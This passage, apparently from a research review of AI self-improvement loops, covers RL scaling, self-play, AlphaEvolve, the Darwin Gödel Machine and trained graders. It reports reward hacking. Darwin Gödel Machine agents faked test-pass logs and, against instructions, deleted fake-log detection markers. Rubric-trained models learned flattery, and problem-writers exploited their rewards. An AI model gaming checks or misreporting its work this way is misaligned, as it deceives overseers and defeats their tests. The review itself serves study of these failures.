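where *C* is the computation used so far, *R*₀ the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*ₘ the computation at which the model has made half the total gain, and *B* the steepness. For example, let the score start at 30%, the ceiling be 60%, *B* be 2 and *C*ₘ be 2,000 hours. The score reaches 45% after 2,000 hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58.2% after 8,000. Another 8,000 hours add only 1.3 points.

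In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours accurately predicted the next 50,000. The curve flattens partly because a score cannot exceed 100% and the model and training problems stayed fixed. Once the model masters a problem, all its answers earn the same reward, so it learns nothing more from that problem.

Computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. A different loss function, larger batches and room for longer answers also raised it. A larger model surpassed the small one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. The improvements overlapped, so once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling.

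As with AlphaGo Zero, it was people who redesigned the learning method, not the loop itself. But using greater precision in one layer is a small code change with a measurable effect, the type of improvement Patel and Clark expect AI to find. Checking such a change is automatic but takes a lot of computing time. Each test run of the combined method took 16,000 processor-hours, and some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones.

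Not every run shows a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the computation. The curve for the run trained on mathematics and code flattened, while the curve for the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation. The two curves look almost the same over short stretches, so researchers cannot tell from early results where a ceiling lies. Even the straight line would mean diminishing returns to computation, as in Hex.

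### Models that set their own problems

When a training loop runs out of problems, the model can write new ones itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes and solves programming tasks, with no problems supplied by people. A task might be to predict a program's output, work out which input produced a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Before a task enters training, a computer runs the code to confirm that the task is valid and to obtain the right answer, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. Running the code provides a signal from outside the model. The model earns rewards both for proposing good tasks and for solving them correctly.

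R-Zero does not use that signal. One copy of a model poses problems near the limit of what another copy can solve. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), systems of this type take their reward from the model itself, for instance from how often it gives the same answer to a problem. Such a reward reinforces a mistake that the model usually makes.

Early gains in these loops often fade. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several systems whose gains stalled or reversed over many rounds, in one case because the problem-writer had learned to exploit its reward. According to *R-Diverse*, gains can also fade because problems that look different exercise the same skills, or because problems recur in cycles across rounds. Chen and colleagues discuss a study that found loops avoided collapse through two safeguards, control over which problems enter training and a reward tied to something outside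 the model. When either safeguard failed, the loops usually collapsed.

The number of useful rounds is growing, though. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that R-Zero and a related system peaked in the second round and then declined, while its own system, in which a model also learns to act as judge, was still improving in the tenth. That system gained about 9 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 11 on benchmarks without them. This is evidence against a fixed limit of two or three rounds, but it would show compounding only if the later rounds brought larger gains than the earlier ones.

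### Transfer to tasks with no automatic check

DeepSeek's results measure transfer directly because one stage of training rewarded only performance on reasoning tasks and keeping to one language. The table compares the model before that stage, after it, and at the end of training. The finished model had also learned from general writing examples and from models trained to imitate human preferences.

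| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After reasoning stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

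The reasoning stage greatly improved results in mathematics and on exam questions in other subjects. On two benchmarks of open-ended requests, one score rose by 6 points and the other fell by 4. Large gains on such requests came only after DeepSeek trained the model on them. This fits the prediction that progress on scored tasks spreads mainly to similar tasks. But both open-ended benchmarks measure a language model's preferences, so they might miss improvements in the substance of the answers.

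Transfer also varies from model to model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that only some had carried their gains over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen and Gemma models on identical problems, yet on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse.

Developers can sometimes create a check for a task that lacks one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing tasks into a game of telling identities apart, which a program can score. The resulting model outperformed competing models at summarizing and creative writing, with the largest advantages in novelty and emotion. The study included comparisons by human readers. This is encouraging for training on open-ended tasks, but the gains required a new check and did not come from training on mathematics. A longer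 training run would show whether models that win the game continue to write well.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The benchmarks in these studies consist mostly of problems that people had already solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company attributes the solutions to an internal frontier model. Palazzolo counts 722 papers in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

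One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly closer to the best possible than a standard technique guarantees, so probably no efficient method exists. Lean has checked a version of the proof. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told Aaronson that it introduces a new kind of code with a strange recursive construction, and described it as "some alien craziness". Cheap verification thus let people accept the result before they could follow the argument.

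This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only recombine familiar methods in obvious ways. It does not settle the pass@*k* dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds anything to the base model. To find out, OpenAI would have to take the model from before its reinforcement learning and sample it many thousands of times on the same problems. For proofs with hundreds of steps, greater reliability alone might explain much of the difference.

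OpenAI began training the model on August 28, and by September 21 it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, for which Scientific American reports another proof, certified in Lean. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests that the ability lay mostly in the model and not in an elaborate search around it.

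Few of these discoveries feed directly back into AI development. The new method for multiplying large matrices, the main operation in training neural networks, takes a number of steps that grows as *n*^(9/4). Aaronson gives about *n*^2.373 for earlier methods. But most of the earlier methods that were fastest in theory were too slow for matrices of practical size. The model's skill at finding proofs may matter more to self-improvement than the proofs do, if that skill carries over to AI research. Patel's example of the model that cannot edit videos illustrates that success in mathematics does not guarantee this.

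### Public information about the training

OpenAI's statements about its earlier mathematical systems suggest that these results did not come from training against a proof checker. In 2025, one of its models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal verification tools. Two members of the team told Scientific American that training rewarded good behavior and that they had let the model think for hours at a time. One of them personally graded a set of its test answers.

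In February 2026, an OpenAI researcher described a model that was being trained mainly to think rigorously for many hours. It solved two research problems at first, and at least three more as training continued. In May, OpenAI credited its disproof of a geometry conjecture to a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or given a special procedure for searching through proofs.

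It is unclear from these statements what assigned the rewards, and they concern models that came before the one behind the October results. If Lean scored the later model's proofs during training, the model's success would be the strongest case yet for cheap verification. If a trained grader or people scored them, the model learned from a less reliable verifier, and Lean only certified the results afterward. That would weaken the claim that AI needs a cheap, exact check to make rapid progress, even though the progress was in mathematics.

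## Evolutionary program search with an automatic evaluator

Unlike reinforcement learning, which uses a verifier's scores to change the model, evaluator-driven search leaves the model unchanged and uses the scores to choose which programs the model will try to improve next. Some of the improved programs help train AI models, so a search can improve the successors of the model it uses. Google has published figures for a case where this happened.

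### The search, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. A person supplies a seed program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The seed has to run, but it can be very crude.
2. The system picks a parent program from an archive of scored candidates, along with a few others as inspiration.
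3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with any background material the person has provided.
4. A language model proposes an edit, usually as a list of passages to find and the code to put in their place.
5. The evaluator scores the edited program. It can begin with small, easy tests, so that most bad candidates fail cheaply.
6. Promising programs enter the archive, and the next round begins.

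The archive keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that will be useful later. When Novikov and colleagues turned the archive off and gave the model the same seed program every time, the results were clearly worse. One of AlphaEvolve's best programs was the result of 15 successive edits.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

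AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built in 2023. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the newer system, describes FunSearch as the first demonstration that functions written by a language model could help make a provably correct discovery on an open scientific problem. The two systems differ mainly in scale.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
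| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

A search can benefit from the better models it helps to train only if using better models improves its results. This is true of AlphaEvolve but was not true of FunSearch.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this type, from 1969, needed 49. Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

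Other groups soon built open versions. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, also trains the language model during the search. It made a program used in protein structure prediction over 15% faster than the best human-written versions.

### AlphaEvolve's results on Google's own systems

Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing infrastructure, all of which engineers or software had already optimized.

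| Part | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centers | The rule already in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A kernel for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | A highly optimized design | Fewer bits, same function |
| An attention kernel for running a model | Code optimized by a compiler | 32% faster |

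A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy operation on an AI chip. The Gemini kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size. The engineers collected matrix sizes from real use, ran the search on half of them and measured the result on the other half, which guards against a rule that works only on the sizes it was selected for. They also tested the data center rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and the gain persisted after Google deployed the rule.

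The chip result is the weakest of the four. Software that Google uses later in the design process found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. In two days, it had found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that used to take people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain was probably that large because Klarna's baseline had more room for improvement than Google's. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it does not show whether Google repeated its earlier success there.

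### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

The faster kernel reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" refers to speed, the kernel now takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. The kernel must then have taken up about 5.3% of the original training time, since 18.7% of 5.3% is 1%. Speeding up the kernel can therefore save at most about 5.3% of that time in total.

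If AlphaEvolve kept speeding up the same kernel by 23% for every generation of Gemini, the first round would save 1% of the original training time, the second 0.81% and the third 0.66%. This is the series from the first section with *q* = 0.81, and the total savings would never exceed 5.3%.

If AlphaEvolve instead found a new component in each generation and always cut the remaining training time by 1%, ten generations would save 9.6%. Halving the training time would take 69 generations, or more than 34 years at two generations a year.

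The faster kernel also helps very little with the next search. A 1% saving lets Google train the next model with about 1% more computation. If ability grows with the logarithm of computation, the gain is about 1/230 of what a tenfold increase would give. The slightly better model would then have to find a larger saving than its predecessor did, and there is no evidence in these figures that it could.

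The engineering time saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues estimate that optimizing such a kernel used to take several months of engineering (weeks in the announcement) and now takes days of automated experiments. This speeds up the process of improvement itself, but a better kernel helps the search only through a newly trained model, and they estimate that this feedback loop takes "on the order of months". They call the gains so far moderate. They also suggest improving the next model more directly by training it on what AlphaEvolve discovers, so that it can find similar solutions without a long search.

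### Autoresearch and the easiest gains

Karpathy's autoresearch, the loop that cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, keeps a single version of the training code instead of an archive. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent ran roughly 700 experiments on a 12-layer model and that the 20 or so changes it kept also improved a 24-layer model.

Most of these changes were modest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions new constants for the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training), an extra multiplier inside attention, and different random seeds. A seed only sets the starting conditions of a run, so there is no reason to expect one that works best on a small model to help a large one. Because so many trials were scored on the same held-out text, some of the changes that were kept probably improved the score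 only by luck. The test on the larger model is good evidence that the gains from the changes as a group were not just luck.

Karpathy described the results as real but not yet groundbreaking research. For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible. The agent then changed the network's design as well as its settings, and the training time fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Conventional tuning software could have found better settings but could not have written new parts for the network.

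Cunningham and Shetty, who work at the AI evaluation organization METR, compare such agents to robots picking apples. The robots are fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

*U* = *λ* exp(−*r*ₐ*x*ₐ − *r*ₕ*x*ₕ) + (1 − *λ*) exp(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ),

where *λ* is the share within the agents' reach, *x*ₐ and *x*ₕ are the amounts spent on agents and people, and *r*ₐ and *r*ₕ are the rates at which they find improvements. For example, let *λ* be 30% and *r*ₐ be 1, and suppose people do nothing. The first unit of spending on agents finds 19% of all the improvements, the second 7% and the third less than 3%. The agents never find more than 30%, however long they run.

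In this model, a second agent adds much less than a second person would, because it searches the same branches as the first. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-optimized program by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, and then got stuck until a stronger model or better software was available.

The speedrun offers some support. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new optimizer that came from original human research, reduced the time by 21% and has since been used to train some very large models. Two improvements from AI systems used standard programming techniques and reduced the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, since Muon came early, when there was more time left to save.

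In another version of the contest, the goal is to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. The company Prime Intellect let agents make about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 hours of processor time. The agents needed 2,930 steps, only 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect found them very good at testing settings and combining known methods.

The view that agents find only the easy improvements may already be out of date. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to exhaust another, harder set of improvements, and OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 show how much models can advance within months, at least in mathematics. Their model leaves out the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy improvements for agents. For instance, a new optimizer like Muon gives agents new settings to tune.

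### Limits of the score, the search space and the problem

An evaluator-driven search can improve only what its evaluator measures. For the attention kernel, the evaluator compared the new code's output with the old code's on random inputs. These tests could not prove the code correct for every input, so human experts had to check and approve the final version. Chip designers likewise had to check and approve the change to the circuit.

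The search is also limited to a space that people define. In the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve could change how the matrices were divided but not the multiplication itself, so every candidate gave correct answers and the evaluator only had to measure speed. But such a search could not have discovered a model design that needs fewer multiplications. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the system must start from working code and not from a description in ordinary language.

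Defining the search space and the score can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but mathematicians had suggested most of the problems that led to new results and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only by seeing what the search produced. The experts were now using some of their judgment to write the evaluator instead of to check results.

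Even with a perfect evaluator and a wide search space, a search can't improve on an optimal solution. For multiplying 3×3 matrices, AlphaEvolve found a method with 23 multiplications, the same number as a method from 1976. Nobody knows whether fewer are possible. It lowered the best known bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Novikov and colleagues think that many of the solutions it failed to beat were already optimal. Once a search reaches the optimum, someone has to supply a new problem for it to continue.

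### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to the program that does the searching. Each candidate is a coding agent, a language model plus the software around it, that proposes changes to its own software. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The improved software also worked better with other language models.

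Some versions gamed their checks. An agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, and later treated the log as genuine. The researchers then added a score that penalized such logs and asked the system to increase that score. Some versions did this by deleting the markers used to detect fake logs, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone, and one of them got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the archive preserves every change.

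### An evaluator that changes during the search

In *who evaluates the evaluator*, a team led by the University of Cambridge found that long searches stalled once every candidate scored about equally well (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). The team tried to remove this limit of a fixed evaluator with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its evaluators along with its agents. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that species evolve against each other rather than toward a fixed standard.

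The system keeps its evaluator fixed between checkpoints, because a rising score would not be evidence of improvement if the evaluator kept changing. At each checkpoint, new evaluators compete with the current one on a set of real examples with known answers, and one replaces it only if it is better by a cautious statistical estimate. After a replacement, the system deletes all the old evaluator's scores. In a control experiment that kept those scores, the new evaluator hardly affected the ranking of the agents.

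Retesting agents after each change takes a lot of compute, so the gap between checkpoints doubles each time. A search with 1,000 steps would have ten checkpoints, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. This keeps the amount of retesting roughly proportional to the length of the search.

In programming, Iacob and colleagues added an AI reviewer to the usual test suite. The search reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, partly because asking a reviewer takes far fewer resources than running the tests. In proof writing, the best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. But the hand-built system produced complete proofs more often, 55% of the time against 48%.

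The largest gains came in writing research papers, which no program can score. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of the papers from a search with a fixed evaluator. They accepted 38.8% when the evaluators changed and the amount of search stayed about the same. Five times as much search raised this only to 40.5%, so the gains still leveled off. One of the four reviewers came from the same search, but the papers also did better with the other three. These results don't show whether human experts would find the papers better.

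The known answers limit this method too, since Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that each new evaluator is tied to what those answers can measure. They reduced this limit slightly by rewarding a reviewer for catching AI-written papers that its predecessor had wrongly accepted, which corrected a bias toward such papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, also let an agent's skills and its evaluation metric develop together, on the grounds that many real applications have no reliable metric.

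### The evidence for compounding

None of these searches has shown gains that grow from round to round. AlphaEvolve is the only one whose results are documented to feed back into the model that powers it, with a gain of about 1% per generation. Autoresearch has two published rounds on the same measure. The first cut training time by 11% and the second by 8%, even though the second could draw on ideas from a human contest. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but these show no sign of acceleration.

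The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence that self-improvement can help a search. In a control experiment, the agents still improved, but the part that proposed changes did not benefit from those improvements. This version did much worse, so better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, reports that improvements to the way it generates new agents carried over to other fields and accumulated across runs. These results fit the third kind of self-improvement, in which the process itself gets better. However, the gains can still shrink if the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than the agent's ability to find them. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine also stayed the same, and Sakana AI leaves improving its training to future work.

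Iacob and colleagues expect the effect of stricter evaluators to build up over longer searches, but they have not yet run such searches at scale.

Cunningham and Shetty's model gives a condition for self-sustaining gains. Let *f* be the number of new improvements that come within reach when an agent's reach rises by one unit, and let *β* be the amount each improvement adds to the next generation's reach. A one-unit rise then leads to a further rise of *fβ*, which plays the same role as *q*. If *f* is 20 and *β* is 0.04, *fβ* is 0.8 and the process dies out. If *f* is 30 instead, *fβ* is 1.2 and the process speeds up until the supply of improvements thins out.

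Nobody has measured *f* or *β* for AI research, and Cunningham and Shetty present the model only as a proof of concept. They guess that *f* varies widely between kinds of work. Agents can cheaply test changes to prompts and to the software around a model, so they should be able to find many improvements there. In pretraining, finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a long and expensive run, and Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find much less.

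## Trained graders as a substitute for human judgment

A program can score a training run but not a medical explanation, a short story or a research plan. For such work, developers use trained graders, which are models trained or prompted to judge it. If a grader could learn the judgment of a good doctor or an experienced researcher, self-improvement loops could run in fields where people now have to review every result.

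Trained graders have already replaced human judgment to some extent, helping models write better proofs and better answers to medical questions. But a grader needs a source for its standard of quality, and it has to stay accurate while another model is trained to get high scores from it.

### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric is a list of criteria for answering one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 questions in medicine and as many in science. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, labeled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then used the rubrics to grade the answers of a small model in training. In one version, the reward is

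*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. An answer that recommends all 780 can still earn 1.7 of the rubric's 5.3 points, or 32%, for using the right formula and the patient's data. Another criterion requires the calculation followed by the safer dose. A careless grader might give credit for the calculation alone, which would raise the score to 45%.

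Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. This improved results over marks given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The outside signal comes from reference answers, which the language model reads before writing a rubric. A further experiment on HealthBench showed that these answers affect the results.

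| What the grader used | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

When given a good answer, a model wrote rubrics about as useful as rubrics written by people. This saves a lot of expert time, because one reference answer is enough to grade any number of attempts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) extends the method to research plans, using rubrics that a model extracts from published papers. A frozen copy of the model being trained grades the plans. It has an advantage over the model that writes them because only the grader sees the rubric.

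However, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and on the final HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored well. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are multiple-choice, is smaller but more trustworthy.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Over-optimization occurs when a grader's scores keep rising while true quality falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in the 2022 over-optimization experiments, retraining the grader on new human feedback slowed this process, but each retraining helped less than the one before.

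To detect over-optimization, researchers have a better grader re-score the same outputs. The better grader may have its own biases, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias only shifts that grader's score curve up or down. It cannot make one grader's scores rise while the other's fall. A bias related to something that changes during training, such as answer length, could still have that effect.

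In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on rubric rewards. They trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then re-scored the answers. These judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the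 stronger grader was still improving at the end.

The problem did not show in GPT-4o-mini's own scores, which kept rising. It was also hard to predict from the grader's accuracy before training, when it agreed with the judges on 83% of medical criteria. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

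A better grader does not make up for an incomplete rubric. The three judges preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete than the untrained model's, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the decline, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*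 (2026) lists flattery and self-praise among the other tricks that models learn from rubric training.

### Graders that reason before scoring

A grader that reasons in writing before giving a verdict should be harder to fool. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this with short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using Reddit votes as the outside signal. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They then trained smaller graders to predict this model's verdicts, some by answering immediately and others by reasoning first. Finally, they used each grader to train a story-writing model by having the grader repeatedly choose the better of two stories the model had written.

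The reasoning graders were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but they did worse as trainers in seven of eight comparisons. The 32-billion-parameter model rated the best stories from the other group 126 Elo points higher on average. Writers trained with reasoning graders also lost more after their peak, 130 points compared with 60. One fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 at which a writer ended after training for just as long with an off-the-shelf grader that had never learned from the votes.

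Even within a single grader's training, an earlier version that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that was right 82.3% of the time. Developers who choose a grader by its score on a fixed test may therefore choose the wrong one.

These results do not show that reasoning itself is harmful. The two groups of graders also learned by different methods, and the model used as the standard gives its answers without reasoning, so it may share quirks with the answer-only graders. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only group's story in 42, nearly an even split. No people judged the stories. In one of the apparently successful runs, 94% of the best writer's stories began with the same line, and few readers would consider such repetition good writing.

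### A verifier that is itself checked

A grader that never changes may also limit how far a model can improve. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained by writing calculus problems, solving them and judging its own solutions. Its score on a university integration contest improved by 8%, to 43%, and then leveled off, probably because the judge stayed the same. In a separate test on number puzzles, the model learned to fool the judge under three of four sets of instructions, but under the most explicit set it learned as well as with an exact checker. The researchers could tell which instructions worked because they had that checker, which developers working on essays or research plans would not have.

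Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, improved the grader along with the model it grades. Their system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot read. They trained it in four stages:

1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier learned to list the errors in a proof and predict its score, with a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| for predicting *s*′ when the experts gave *s*.
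2. This reward left a loophole, since the verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the errors. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's reports, and a meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. Using it in training raised the average quality of the reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.
3. A prover learned to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score counts for 76% of its reward and the honesty of the assessment for 24%. If a proof is worthless, the prover can earn 0.24 by admitting this accurately and nothing by claiming success.
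4. As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find. The verifier then examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the errors it reported. Confirmed errors became training data for a better verifier.

Mathematicians provided the outside signal in the first two stages. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels, and spot checks showed that the automatic ones agreed well with expert judgment.

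The gains held up when human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It optimized its proofs heavily, revising a pool of them for up to 16 rounds or until one passed 64 checks in a row. If the verifier detects an error only 10% of the time, 64 independent checks will catch it 99.9% of the time, but repetition does not help with types of error that the verifier never detects.

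This is the best evidence that a trained grader can replace human judgment in a long loop. But it comes from a field where experts can point to the wrong step and usually agree about it, and a poor research direction has no such step. Shao and colleagues also report results only for the finished system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement compounded from round to round.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

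Part of research taste is knowing which ideas are worth trying, and a grader could learn this from the many past experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers and removed the benchmark results. After training on 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 with a search tool picked the more successful idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without this training, it did about as well as guessing.

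On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five human experts. That is a difference of only seven pairs, though the experts did no better than chance. On another 33 pairs, built from unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system beats chance. Even modest accuracy would be useful, because people took more than 100 hours on average to implement each of these ideas.

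*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy for a model with only 8 billion parameters. The model judged 77.1% of pairs from language processing correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, its accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. Guessing would give 25% here, because a model has to choose the correct idea in both orders. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to new fields.

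Mule and colleagues also tried to make their model explain its predictions, with mixed success. One version stopped writing out its reasoning. When they penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before giving its prediction. Another version's explanation was often that one idea was more recent, even when neither description gave a date.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained graders to predict which of two papers from the same field and period was cited more. Their best grader, given the titles and abstracts, picked the right paper 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4. They then used a smaller grader to train another model to propose research ideas, rewarding it for promising ones. Three leading language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases.

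Most of this gain did not depend on citations, since the trained model still won 73% of the time under a grader that had never seen citation data. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so the model may have learned mainly to make ideas sound important. Papers on fashionable topics also get more citations, and citation counts are weak evidence of whether a method works.

### Anthropic's test of the next step

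Anthropic's test of research judgment is closer to daily work. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, a Claude judge preferred the best model's next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

These percentages are hard to interpret because of how the moments were selected. Anyone's suggestion is likely to look good next to a choice that turned out badly, so a second researcher of equal skill should also win more than half the time. The best model won 64% of the time against poor choices and 20% of the time against the 127 good choices in Anthropic's comparison set. At those rates, it would match researchers overall, winning half the time, only if about 68% of their choices were poor.

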